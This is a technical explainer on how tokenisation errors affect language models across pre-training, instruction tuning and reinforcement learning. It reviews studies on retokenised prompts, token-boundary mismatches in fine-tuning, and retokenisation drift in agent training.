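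Longer training appears to help with noise too. The published Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters loses 8% of its accuracy to English noise, while the researchers' own model with the same tokeniser loses 15%. For Gemma 2, the figures are 2% for the published 2-billion-parameter model and 16% for theirs. The published models had far more training, but also different data and sometimes different methods, so training length may not explain the whole gap. More training text alone is probably not enough at a small scale. When the researchers increased one model's training from about 100 to 170 billion tokens, its average drop barely changed, from 22% to 24%.

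In both comparisons, scale appears to substantially reduce errors caused by typos. Chai and colleagues likewise found that larger models were less sensitive to typos but still affected by them. Scale helps much less with unusual formatting, especially when the characters are rare in the training text.

### Does splitting words make answers worse?

The altered questions in *TokSuite* contain deliberate changes, so they don't show how much damage tokenisation does to ordinary text. Pawar and colleagues looked for this damage by giving each input a "tokenisation penalty" and checking whether models failed more often when the penalty was high.

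In one example, a small Phi-3.5 model had to judge whether a sentence about ostriches putting their heads into the sand implies a second sentence. It answered correctly when the ostriches "hide" their heads in the second sentence, but not when they "bury" them. The tokeniser keeps "hide" whole and splits "bury" into "b" and "ury".

Their best penalty takes account of the context. For a word w that the tokeniser splits into k pieces, it is

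penalty(w) = (v / k) × Σ (1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to piece i given the preceding text. The weight v is 2 for verbs, common nouns, adjectives and adverbs, and 1 for other words. Unsplit words have no penalty.

For example, the tokeniser splits "antibiotics" into "ant", "ib", "iot" and "ics". Suppose the model gives these pieces probabilities of 0.02, 0.90, 0.98 and 0.99. The penalty is (2/4) × (0.98 + 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.01), or about 0.56. If an earlier mention of bacteria raises the first probability to 0.40, the penalty falls to about 0.37.

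Pawar and colleagues tested four models on seven tasks. In 17 of the 28 combinations, the inputs that a model got wrong had a significantly higher average penalty than those it got right, when an input's penalty was measured as either the highest word penalty in the text or the average of the three highest. The effect appeared on more tasks for models with smaller vocabularies, which split more words.

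This correlation has other plausible explanations. Tokenisers tend to split rare words, and rare words often appear in harder questions. The penalty also uses the model's own predictions, so it partly measures how surprising the text is. Even a simple count of split words gave a significant result in 12 of the 28 combinations. On a set of school mathematics problems, the total number of tokens predicted errors for all four models, while the contextual penalty mostly did not. Longer problems are probably harder however the tokeniser splits them.

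The ostrich example has a similar weakness, because it changes the word as well as the tokens. A causal test would have to keep the text the same and change only the tokenisation. Pawar and colleagues claim only a correlation and describe bad tokenisation as a "weak cause" of failures. Their results are consistent with split words doing some harm in ordinary text, but can't show how much.

### Training on more than one split

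If models learn spelling from the different ways related words are split, developers could deliberately provide more of this variety. In 2020, Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita proposed BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some of the tokeniser's merges during training. In the earlier example, "renew" is normally one token, but if the tokeniser skips the last merge, the model receives "·re" and "new". The next time the word occurs, it may be whole again or split elsewhere. The model therefore learns that different token sequences can stand for the same word.

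This could also help with under-trained tokens left over from merges, such as "rastructure". Skipping the merge that absorbs it into "Infrastructure" would make the token appear in the tokenised training text, giving its embedding some useful updates. It would not help with a string like " SolidGoldMagikarp" if that string does not occur anywhere in the training text.

The method requires more computation because splitting words produces longer sequences. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *StochasTok*, describe the extra computation required by dropout and character-level methods as significant and the benefits as inconsistent. Their own, simpler method varies the splits at random during training. They report that it greatly changes the representations a model learns and that the model picks up spelling-level detail in addition to what it learns from standard tokenisation.

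*TokSuite* gives an idea of the drawbacks in the extreme case, where the tokeniser splits everything into bytes. Its byte-level tokeniser, ByT5, uses 4.4 tokens per English word, while the others use between 1.1 and 1.8. With the same number of training tokens, the ByT5 model was trained on 100 gigabytes of text, compared with 452 for the model with the Llama 3.2 tokeniser. The ByT5 model lost only 4% of its accuracy to English spelling and grammar errors, while the Llama 3.2 model lost 11%, but it was also less accurate on clean questions, at 80% compared with 87%. Randomly splitting a small share of tokens should have much smaller drawbacks, since most words stay whole.

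At least one major developer has used a limited form of this idea. DeepSeek-V3's tokeniser has tokens that combine punctuation with a line break, and its developers randomly split some of them during training. This was meant to prepare the model for prompts that end with punctuation but no line break. No comparison of the model with and without this step appears to have been published, so the benefit is unknown.

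### Rare tokens

More training text can improve a rare token's embedding only if the token occurs in that text. A token that appears once in every billion tokens would occur 100 times in 100 billion tokens of training text and 10,000 times in 10 trillion. The larger number may be enough for the model to learn a usable embedding.

Making the model larger doesn't change how often a token occurs either, although a larger model may learn more from each example. From the 8- to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the number of tokens the model failed to repeat fell by only 14%, while the number that caused only spelling or counting errors fell by 43%. The gap was wider between the two Gemma models that Land and Bartolo tested. The smaller one had about four times as many confirmed under-trained tokens, but other differences in training could have contributed.

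Scale therefore helps least with tokens whose embeddings hardly changed during training, although these are the tokens most in need of improvement. A larger model makes better use of what it has learned about a token, but it has learned very little about these.

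## What does instruction tuning correct?

Given a prompt split into single characters, a base model tends to produce garbled text, while instruction-tuned versions usually write a normal reply. This is surprising because instruction tuning (SFT) seems poorly suited to correcting tokenisation errors. It uses far less text than pre-training, so it offers few new examples of rare tokens, and a token absent from that text gets no update to its input embedding. Developers also encode the text canonically, so the model gets no practice with unusual splits.

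Zheng and colleagues (*Broken Tokens?*, NeurIPS 2025) measured how much accuracy instruction-tuned models keep when the same text is split into different tokens, then looked for the stage of training that determines how much they keep.

### How much accuracy survives an unusual split

They tested three models on 20 benchmarks, including science questions, general knowledge, reading and mathematics. Each prompt came in its canonical form, in a random split and in single characters. For the random split, a program chose with equal probability among all the ways of cutting the canonical tokens into smaller ones. The results use this measure:

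retention = score with retokenised prompts / score with canonical prompts

The table gives average retention over all the benchmarks, followed by accuracy on one of them, the multiple-choice science test ARC-Easy.

| Model | Retention, random splits | Retention, single characters | ARC-Easy, normal tokens | ARC-Easy, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 94.4% | 90.8% |
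| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 91.3% | 69.8% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 85.4% | 36.4% |

Retention overstates weak results because it includes accuracy that a model could get by guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options. When the input is split into single characters, OLMo-2's accuracy on ARC-Easy falls from 85.4% to 36.4%. It retains 43% of its accuracy, but only (36.4 − 25) / (85.4 − 25), or 19%, of its advantage over guessing.

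Zheng and colleagues varied how finely the text was split by using BPE-dropout to skip between 10% and 90% of the tokeniser's merges. Models generally kept less of their normal accuracy as the number of tokens rose. Those with higher normal accuracy kept more of it, though three models are too few to establish a rule.

All three models were instruction-tuned, so these results alone can't show that tuning made them robust. Tuning also doesn't guarantee accurate answers, as the OLMo-2 results show.

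### The stage at which the writing improves

To find out when robustness appears, Zheng and colleagues compared the base, SFT, DPO and final versions of OLMo 2 and of Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1. They used open-ended instructions from a test called AlpacaEval, split into single characters, and scored the replies in three ways:

- Spelling is the share of words that appear in a list of the 10,000 most common English words. One-letter words don't count, because base models sometimes repeat a single letter.
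- Grammar is 1 minus the number of grammatical mistakes per word. A reply with a spelling score below 0.5 gets zero, since a grammar checker may find no mistakes in gibberish.
- Win rate is how often a language model acting as judge prefers the reply to one that the model gave to the normally tokenised instruction.

The base models scored at most 0.317 for spelling and 0.260 for grammar. The later versions did better on all three measures, and much of the improvement came at the SFT stage.

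Spelling and grammar measure only how a reply is written. The win rate also reflects whether the reply answers the instruction, but the researchers did not run the 20 benchmarks on the base models. The comparison is therefore good evidence that SFT stops the garbled writing, but much weaker evidence that it helps a model find the right answer. OLMo-2's final version shows that a model can write fluently after SFT and still do little better than guessing on ARC-Easy.

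### Which part of the tuning matters

SFT differs from pre-training in several ways: the training text contains instructions and responses, a template marks where each begins, and the loss normally covers only the response. Zheng and colleagues separated the effects of these features by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 3.2 1B several times, changing one feature each time. They again tested the resulting models on instructions split into single characters.

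| Fine-tuning | Spelling score |
|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 0.786 |
| Loss on the instruction as well as the response | Robustness remained |
| Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels instead of the chat template | Robustness remained |
| No template | 0.070 |
| Template, but no real instructions | 0.181 |

After SFT with the loss computed on the whole sequence, as in pre-training, the model still wrote coherent replies. Restricting the loss to the reply is therefore not what makes the replies coherent.

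A chat template usually marks the turns of a conversation with reserved tokens. The plain labels worked too, so the model doesn't need reserved tokens to distinguish an instruction from a reply. But the base models in the stage comparison received similar labels and still produced garbled text, so a model apparently has to learn from training what the labels mean.

In the version without a template, the researchers joined each instruction directly to its response. The model trained on the same instructions and well-written responses, yet its spelling score fell sharply. Training on well-written responses therefore can't explain the robustness. However, the test prompts had no template either, so nothing marked the end of the instruction, and the model may have continued the instruction instead of responding to it.

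For the last version, the researchers discarded the instructions and split each response in two, presenting the first part as the user's message and the rest as the reply, with the full chat template between them. The resulting low score rules out the template as a sufficient cause. The reply always continued the user's message, so nothing in this data trained the model to change its style at the marker.

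Together, the results suggest that a model must learn to treat the prompt and the reply as separate turns with a recognisable boundary between them. The evidence comes from one small model and one dataset, and the scores again reflect the writing more than the correctness of the answer.

### Does the model still treat the words as misspelled?

According to Zheng and colleagues, a base model treats unusual tokenisation as misspelling and imitates it, while supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reply fluently anyway. If so, the base and fine-tuned models should both interpret retokenised words correctly while still treating them as misspelled.

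The researchers tested this on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 common English words. In one task, the model had to repeat a word given as single-character tokens, correcting any typos. In the other, it had to say which of two words was misspelled, such as "farmer" in single-character tokens and "farme", a real misspelling, in normal tokens.

| Model | Repeating the word | Identifying the misspelling |
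|---|---|---|
| Base | 90.8% | 48.2% |
| Instruction-tuned | 92.0% | 55.8% |

The repetition scores are almost equal, so the base model recognised most of the words before instruction tuning. Jain and colleagues similarly found that OLMo-2-7B could match an oddly split passage to its normal form. Most of the repair on the input side therefore seems to come from pre-training.

Guessing between two words gives a score of 50% on average. The models should have picked the real misspelling nearly every time if they treated the retokenised word as correctly spelled, and scored close to zero if they treated it as much worse than the misspelling. Scores near 50% fit the idea that they treated both words as about equally wrong.

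A simpler explanation, that the models were bad at the task, also fits the results. A version of the task with both words in normal tokens would test this, but the paper reports no such result. The instruction-tuned model may also be slightly able to tell the words apart. If the test used each of the 500 words once, the standard error for a guessing model would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. The model's score of 55.8% would then be 2.6 standard errors above chance.

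The ablations and the word tests support different parts of the explanation. There is good evidence that SFT stops a model from imitating an apparent error. The evidence that the model still interprets the input as misspelled after SFT is suggestive but weaker.

### Languages other than English

English has an advantage in these tests because tokenisers and models both learn from large amounts of it. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested three instruction-tuned models on six tasks in 27 languages, including English. The table gives the average relative loss of accuracy.

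| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

The same version of Llama lost about half as much on the English benchmarks (12.3% and 20.6%). The tasks were different, so language may not explain the whole gap.

Retokenised prompts are also longer, and length alone could reduce accuracy. Ghosh and Jyothi checked this with splits that used no more than 5% more tokens than the canonical one. These are some of their results for multiple-choice science questions:

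| Language | Normal tokens | Retokenised, similar length |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0% | 87.9% |
| French | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| Chinese | 86.9% | 86.7% |
| German | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| Hindi | 66.9% | 62.5% |
| Nepali | 57.6% | 50.8% |
| Hungarian | 78.9% | 71.1% |

Across the 24 languages in this check, the average loss was 2.8 percentage points. Moving token boundaries can therefore hurt performance without making the prompt much longer, although it had almost no effect in English, French and Chinese. With random splits of any length, even the most robust model lost 6.5 points on these questions, so finer splitting increases the loss. Splits this close to the original length also change fewer boundaries, so the check can't separate the effect of extra length from the effect of changing more boundaries.

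Ghosh and Jyothi connect the differences between languages to fragmentation, the number of tokens that the tokeniser normally uses per word. They fitted this equation to the science questions in four languages:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × C + c × F

p is the probability of a correct answer with a random split. C is 1 if the model answered correctly with normal tokens and 0 if it didn't, and F is the question's fragmentation. A negative c means that the model is more likely to get a question wrong with a random split if the tokeniser normally splits the question's words into more pieces.

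For English, c was −1.11, so an extra 0.1 tokens per word multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^−0.111, or about 0.89. The values were −0.97 for Chinese, −0.15 for Italian and −0.14 for Basque. Each calculation compares questions within one language, so it doesn't directly test why Hungarian suffers more than English. The amount of training text in each language could also matter, but the paper doesn't isolate its effect.

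A small loss of accuracy when text is split into single characters can even be a sign of poor tokenisation. The main comparison leaves out nine languages, including Gujarati, because Qwen3's tokeniser already splits them almost into single characters. A typical Gujarati sentence has only about 13 valid tokenisations in Qwen3, compared with about 10^60 in Gemma 3. Splitting Gujarati science questions into single characters therefore changes little for Qwen3, whose accuracy falls from 54.3% to 52.8%, while Gemma 3's falls from 60.8% to 50.3%.

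The multilingual results also complicate the suggestion by Zheng and colleagues that writing a free answer in normal tokens helps a model recover. Ghosh and Jyothi found that random splits harmed free answers more than multiple-choice answers overall. One of their two free-answer tasks requires copying a phrase from the retokenised passage, which may be unusually hard, but the other consists of mathematics problems. Writing a reply evidently doesn't always make up for a badly tokenised prompt.

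Besides harming the wording of replies, retokenisation appears to affect the internal processing of instruction-tuned models. In another experiment, the researchers took the final vector at the last token of a sentence and searched for the translation with the most similar vector. For all three models, this search found fewer correct translations after retokenisation. The vector is an imperfect summary of the sentence, because the model also uses it to predict the next token.

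### Fine-tuning on varied splits

If ordinary instruction tuning leaves some of the input error in place, developers could vary how the fine-tuning text is split into tokens. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and multiple-choice tasks about the letters in words. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

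Fine-tuning does not always make a model robust to random token splits. After fine-tuning on canonical tokens alone, the model did the tasks well but lost 29.8% of its accuracy when the test questions were split randomly. The test compares the probabilities of fixed answers, so the model can't imitate misspellings in the question, and learning to reply in a different style from the question's can't improve its accuracy.

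When the fine-tuning text contained enough random splitting, accuracy stayed almost constant however finely the researchers split the test questions. Accuracy on normal tokens did not fall. The training set had 10,000 examples, each in ten randomly split versions.

Letter tasks may be especially sensitive to how text is split into tokens. In a separate test of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Steger and colleagues retokenised only the final question after ten normally tokenised examples. Accuracy fell by 11.5 points on the letter tasks, but by only 1.2 to 5.2 points on six general benchmarks.

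Ghosh and Jyothi found that varied splits helped much less on general science questions. They fine-tuned a model on 1,116 English questions and tested it in all their languages. The baseline scores match those of Qwen3 8B. The table compares 30 identical canonical copies of each question with 30 copies covering a wide range of splits.

| Fine-tuning | Accuracy, normal tokens | Accuracy, random splits | Relative loss from random splits |
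|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 9.4% |
| 30 varied copies | 81.8% | 74.8% | 8.6% |

Most of the gain on normal tokens came from practice with the questions, since training on the canonical copies produced it too. Training on the varied copies added about a point on random splits. It raised accuracy with both kinds of input, but the relative loss was the same afterwards as before. The paper calls the method an effective mitigation, which is fair for accuracy on retokenised prompts but not for the gap between them and normal prompts.

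The two experiments differ in model, task, amount of data and training settings, so it's unclear which difference explains the results. They show that varied fine-tuning can remove most of the sensitivity on a narrow task, but they don't establish that it does so in general.

### Errors that fine-tuning can introduce

Fine-tuning can also create a tokenisation error of its own. A training example consists of several parts, such as the user's message, the template's markers and the response. Some training software encodes each part separately and joins the token sequences. The software that later runs the model may join the text first and encode it all at once. For two pieces of text A and B, the results can differ:

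encode(A) + encode(B) ≠ encode(A + B)

The tokeniser may merge characters across the boundary, or treat the beginning of a text differently from the middle. Encoding the parts separately is useful in training because it identifies which tokens belong to the response, so the software can leave the others out of the loss.

hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* gives an example from a version of Mistral 7B. The text is "Ok", a line break and a marker that opens the next turn. Encoded in parts, it becomes tokens 6504, 13 and 32001. Encoded together, it becomes 6504 and 32001, because the line break disappears. If a developer fine-tunes the model on the longer sequence, users will later send it a sequence that differs from every training example at this point.

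The mismatch in another of its examples is harder to notice. The opening bracket of an instruction marker in Llama 2's chat format is token 518, which includes a preceding space, when the software encodes the parts separately, but token 29961 when it encodes them together. Decoding either token by itself prints the same bracket, so a developer who inspects tokens one by one can miss the difference.

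hamel.dev doesn't measure how such mismatches affect a model's answers. A single changed token is a tiny disturbance compared with a whole prompt in single characters, which suggests that many mismatches are harmless. But this token belongs to the template, and the ablations on Llama 3.2 1B show that the template helps a model separate the instruction from its reply. Nobody appears to have tested whether changing one template token weakens that separation.

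A mismatch can also disrupt training. Hugging Face's *Supervised Fine-tuning Trainer*, which documents an old version of a widely used training tool, describes a failure with Llama 2. The tool searched each example for the heading before the assistant's response, to find where the loss should begin. The heading starts with three hash signs, which are one token (835) when encoded alone but two (2277 and 29937) after a line break, so the tool couldn't find the heading and stopped with an error. Encoding the heading with a line break in front and cutting off the extra tokens fixed this. The current version, described in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, also accepts examples that already separate the prompt from the response.

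Research on question answering has measured a related mismatch, in which an answer is tokenised differently from the same words in the passage. *Tokenization Consistency Matters for Generative Models on Extractive NLP Tasks* (Sun, Qi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the year 1912, which is one token in the passage, where it follows a space, but becomes "19" and "12" when encoded separately as an answer. The model must then learn to translate between the two forms instead of copying the answer. With the tokeniser of BART, an early language model, the mismatch affected 96.1% of the training examples in SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

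The researchers fine-tuned BART once with separately encoded answers and once with answer tokens taken directly from the passage. They scored the results with F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. After training on SQuAD, the version trained on passage tokens averaged 49.5 on seven other question sets, compared with 47.8 for the other version. It also learned faster and gave fewer answers that did not appear in the passage. BART is much smaller and older than today's chat models, so the size of the effect may not carry over. However, the comparison isolates the tokenisation of the answers as the cause.

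Developers usually avoid a boundary mismatch by following the same procedure in training and in use. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* recommends applying the template and tokenising the text in one step. If a developer does this in two steps, the tokeniser may add a start-of-text marker when the template has already added one, and the duplicate can reduce the model's performance.

Another solution is to move the boundary to a place where the tokens stay the same. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes a training method that keeps a model's reasoning but replaces its answer with a reference answer. The tag before the answer ends in ">", which the tokeniser may merge with whatever follows, so the method ends the reasoning just before the ">". A widely used testing tool described in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) moves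 any space at the end of a prompt to the start of the answer, because most tokenisers group a space with the word after it.

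## What does reinforcement learning correct, and what does it leave?

Developers usually follow SFT with one or more of DPO, RLHF and RLVR. DPO trains the model on existing pairs of answers, while RLHF and RLVR train it on answers it writes itself. Learning from its own answers limits which tokenisation errors a model can correct.

### From the base model to RLVR

Jain and colleagues used two scores to test OLMo-2-7B on the 164 Python tasks in HumanEval after each stage of training. An answer is correct if the program passes the task's tests.

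The first, pass@k, is the estimated chance that at least one of k answers to the normally tokenised prompt is correct. If the model has written n answers to a task and c of them are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the chance of choosing only wrong ones. With 10 answers, 3 of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

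The other score, pass@retok(k), uses the same formula, but each of the n answers comes from a differently tokenised copy of the prompt. The model always picks the most probable next token, so its answers can differ only because of the tokenisation. The researchers used the canonical tokenisation of each prompt and 30 random retokenisations at each of five splitting rates, for a total of 151 versions.

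Both scores rose gradually during pre-training, jumped at SFT, rose further at DPO and barely changed at RLVR. At every stage, the model failed more often with retokenised prompts.

These results could mean that the model became more robust to unusual splits, or just that it became better at programming. Jain and colleagues conclude that post-training plays a dominant role in making the model less sensitive to tokenisation, but also that robustness follows general ability and is not a separate skill. The parallel rise in accuracy supports only the second conclusion. Suppose accuracy rises from 20% to 60% with canonical prompts and from 10% to 30% with retokenised ones. Accuracy triples in both cases, but retokenisation still halves it. A better test would take the tasks that the model solves with canonical prompts both before and after a training stage, and count how many it fails at each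 point when the prompts are retokenised.

The final model is still sensitive to tokenisation. Its pass@retok(k) rises with k, but would stay flat if the model gave the same answer to every split of a prompt. The small gain at RLVR is weak evidence about RLVR in general, since it comes from one model and one benchmark, and the RLVR stage may have trained mainly on other kinds of task.

These results don't cover RLHF, because OLMo 2 goes from SFT to DPO and then RLVR. The comparison of training stages by Zheng and colleagues also leaves it out. The results for DPO and RLVR don't show what RLHF would do, because RLHF depends on a learned reward model, which also takes tokens as input and could have tokenisation errors of its own. Measuring the effect of RLHF would require testing the same model on retokenised prompts immediately before and after that stage.

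Safety training also transfers imperfectly to non-canonical input, according to earlier work cited by Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*

### Which tokens can reinforcement learning reach?

RLHF and RLVR commonly update the model with a policy gradient, which makes the tokens of a successful answer more probable and those of an unsuccessful one less probable. The size of the change depends on the answer's advantage, A. A common method samples several answers to the same prompt and calculates

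A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

At a position where the vector at the top of the network is h, a plain gradient step with learning rate η changes the output vector of token j by

change in wⱼ = η A (yⱼ − pⱼ) h

Here pⱼ is the probability of token j, and yⱼ is 1 if the model sampled token j at that position and 0 otherwise. In pre-training, yⱼ was 1 for the correct token from the training text.

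If the model doesn't sample token j, the change is −ηApⱼh. For a token with a probability of one in a billion, this is a billionth of ηAh. The change points away from h after a good answer and towards h after a bad one, so many of these changes should partly cancel. The Adam optimiser may enlarge them, but it can't add information about when the token would be correct.

As in the other training stages, a token's input embedding gets no gradient if the token is absent from the text, which in reinforcement learning is the prompts and the sampled answers.

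How often would a model sample such a token? In a run of one million answers with 1,000 tokens each, the expected number of samples is

10⁶ × 10³ × 10⁻⁹ = 1

This assumes that the token has the same probability at every position. Even then, the chance that it never occurs is e⁻¹, or about 37%. Many training runs also exclude improbable tokens from sampling. Dong and Qin, for example, sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. With that setting, the expected number of occurrences is practically zero.

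A developer could try to fix this with an RLVR task that asks the model to repeat the token. Suppose the model writes eight answers to each prompt and gives the required token a probability of one in a billion. The chance that any of the eight contains it is about eight in a billion, so almost certainly all eight fail and receive the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from them. A single SFT example containing the token would change the token's output vector by almost the full ηh, because the example supplies a token that the model would almost never choose. DPO can also supply it if the developer includes it in a preferred answer.

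RLVR might still teach the model to avoid the bad token. An automatic check usually reads the text, not the token IDs, so the model could earn the reward by spelling the string with other tokens. The original token's vectors would remain unrepaired. This possibility is inferred from how the reward works, not from an observed result.

### Training on tokens the model never chose

Retokenisation drift can disrupt reinforcement learning if the training software receives only the text of an answer. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) gives an example in which the model generates "Hel" and then "lo", but decoding and re-encoding turn them into the single token "Hello". The training step then scores a token the model never generated.

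Suppose the model gives "Hello" a probability of 0.7 and "Hel" 0.01, and the answer has an advantage of 1. The table shows the effect on the two output vectors at that position.

| Token | Update on the sampled tokens | Update after re-encoding |
|---|---|---|
| "Hel" | +0.99ηh | −0.01ηh |
| "Hello" | −0.70ηh | +0.30ηh |

Both signs are reversed. The answer was good, but the update makes the token that led to it slightly less likely. The error also affects the rest of the answer, because one changed token alters the context in which the model evaluates every later one (*T1*, 2026).

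Drift became a practical concern with the training of agents, models that use tools over many steps. To run a tool, the software has to decode the model's output and find the request in it. It then adds the result and often sends the whole conversation back as text. In October 2025, the team behind Agent Lightning, Microsoft's software for training agents, described the problem in *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post on the blog of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. They gave two causes besides the existence of several token sequences for one text:

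- Software may reformat a tool request, for example by changing its spaces. It may even repair mistakes in it, which hides them from training.
- The program that generates the answers and the one that trains the model may use different chat templates.

Both usually change the text as well as the tokens.

Training software can often correct for small differences between the model that wrote an answer and the model being updated by multiplying each token's update by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for that token. The Agent Lightning team argues that this can't correct retokenisation drift, because the tokens used in training aren't the same as the tokens that were generated.

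Dong and Qin prove a related result for a very simple model that can produce only the strings aa, ab, ba and bb. In one version, each string is a token, and in the other, each letter is. Both versions start with the same probabilities, and both sample ab. When each string is a token, a training step of strength λ changes the balance between the other strings:

change in log(p(ba) / p(bb)) = λ (p(bb) − p(ba))

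If p(ba) is 0.3 and p(bb) is 0.1, the change is −0.2λ. When each letter is a token, this ratio depends only on which letter follows an initial b. The sampled string starts with a, so the step leaves the ratio unchanged, whatever weight the software gives that string. The two versions can agree only if λ is zero, meaning no training. The proof covers models that store each probability separately, not neural networks, whose shared weights might behave differently.

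### How often drift occurs and how much it matters

To measure drift, Dong and Qin had four models answer 256 prompts eight times each in three settings. They decoded every answer, encoded it again and compared the tokens. The table gives the share of answers in which at least one token changed.

| Model | Three-digit addition | School maths problems | School maths problems, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
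| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.20% | 4.05% | 5.18% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.05% | 0.39% | 0.15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34% | 0.24% | 0.05% |

In every setting, at most 0.08% of sampled tokens changed. Of the 274 places where the tokens differed, 201 were merges of tokens such as "Hel" and "lo".

In a separate experiment, they measured how sensitive training is to such changes. They took a copy of Qwen2.5 0.5B that was learning three-digit addition and calculated two updates from the same batch of eight answers, one with the original tokens and one with some tokens split in two. If u and v are two updates, the difference between them is

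c = |u − v| / ((|u| + |v|) / 2)

They compared this with the difference between the updates from two separate batches:

R = (average c after splitting tokens) / (average c between different batches)

Splitting one random token per answer, about one in 25 tokens, gave an R of 0.56, meaning the update shifted more than half as far as it would have with different data. Splitting the earliest possible token had 1.65 times the effect of splitting the latest. The shifts pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they might add up during training instead of cancelling out. However, this consistency was measured only within individual checkpoints, and the shared direction may change as training goes on.

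These experiments changed at least 3% of tokens, about 37 times the highest share found in the audit of ordinary drift. They also split tokens, whereas real re-encoding mostly merges them.

The effect on final accuracy is unclear even with 10% of the tokens split. In 18 pairs of training runs on school maths, the version trained on the original tokens finished ahead 14 times, and its average lead was 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 3.8). The researchers' planned analysis left out two pairs and gave a clearer advantage of 2.9 points (1.0 to 4.6). They give that result less weight because the exclusion rule favoured the version with the original tokens by removing pairs in which it did badly. All the runs used a fixed set of answers, whereas RLVR normally generates new ones as the model changes.

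Drift at the natural rate therefore probably makes little difference in short maths exercises. It could matter more for agents, which produce longer conversations and pass their output through more software. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a training system for agents, warns that uncorrected mismatches make the model worse. But Dong and Qin point out that earlier accounts of drift, including those by the Agent Lightning team and LMSYS, give good reasons to avoid it without measuring its effect on an update.

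### Passing the token numbers through unchanged

The remedy is to keep the sampled token numbers and train on exactly those. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) reduces this to one rule: never re-encode decoded tokens. The software appends the model's tokens to a list. It decodes them to find tool requests but never rebuilds the list from that text. When a tool returns a result, the software encodes only the new message and appends it.

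This works if adding a tool result leaves the tokens of the earlier conversation unchanged. Hugging Face tested the chat templates of 19 model families, and 18 met this condition. Qwen3's template failed because it removed an empty reasoning block from the previous turn, and a one-line change fixed this.

Developers have widely adopted the practice of carrying the sampled token IDs through to training. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on the model of that name, describes it as critical when generation and training run at the same time. *ProRL Agent* (2026) and *Polar* (2026) describe systems that do this, and vLLM can now return the token IDs along with the text.

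Restoring the original tokens only at the training stage can move the error to the next turn. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the model samples "h" and "aving", but the software re-encodes the word as "hav" and "ing" before the model writes its next response. If the trainer puts "h" and "aving" back, it evaluates the next response in a context the model never received. The system therefore joins two turns into one training sequence only if the tokens match exactly, and otherwise starts a new sequence. This avoids the mismatch but requires more computation. During the training of a coding agent, only 36% of its attempts stayed in one sequence, though summaries and sub-agents also caused breaks.

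Some agents replace old turns with a summary when the conversation becomes too long, which removes the tokens the model wrote in those turns from its context. Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the last such change as a fixed prompt and training only on what follows, which can leave little of a long conversation to learn from.

Preserving tokens can also cause a mismatch after training. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that the stored conversation may differ from the text the chat template produces in the finished product. Even a missing line break or an extra space can make the model considerably worse. The model's developers therefore compare the two texts after every generation step.

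The remedy corrects the training signal but doesn't repair poorly learned tokens. It gives the model some practice with non-canonical sequences, since the model's own unusual splits stay in its context and in the training data. At the rates Dong and Qin measured, the model gets very little of this practice.

### What reasoning models can solve by spelling words out

Developers use RLVR to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models can work around the problem of letters hidden inside tokens by first spelling a word as separate characters, then counting or changing those characters as ordinary tokens. The original token's embedding doesn't have to change, but the model must know how the token is spelled.

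Hou and colleagues tested this in January 2026 with SubTokenTest, a set of 1,700 questions covering ten kinds of practical task. The table compares two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4. Scores are the share of answers that are exactly correct or, for aligned tables, the share of tables with straight columns.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Average tokens, V3 and R1 |
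|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a text from keystrokes | 0% | 94% | 0% | 100% | 21 and 2,102 |
| Read a Sokoban game map | 79% | 99% | 48% | 98% | 331 and 1,478 |
| Find diagonal lines on a Gomoku board | 30% | 81% | 34% | 94% | 2,213 and 13,801 |
| Encode and decode ciphers | 30% | 43% | 25% | 40% | 814 and 14,971 |
| Write an aligned table | 41% | 24% | 21% | 36% | 425 and 15,281 |

(The token counts for keystrokes and Gomoku also include a related subtask.)

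The reasoning models nearly solve the keystroke and map tasks, and DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning shows it breaking rows of the Gomoku board into single characters. But R1 uses about four times as many tokens as V3 on the Sokoban maps and about a hundred times as many on the keystroke tasks. In one case, it used more than 12,000 tokens repeating the same reasoning about a simple row of the Gomoku board.

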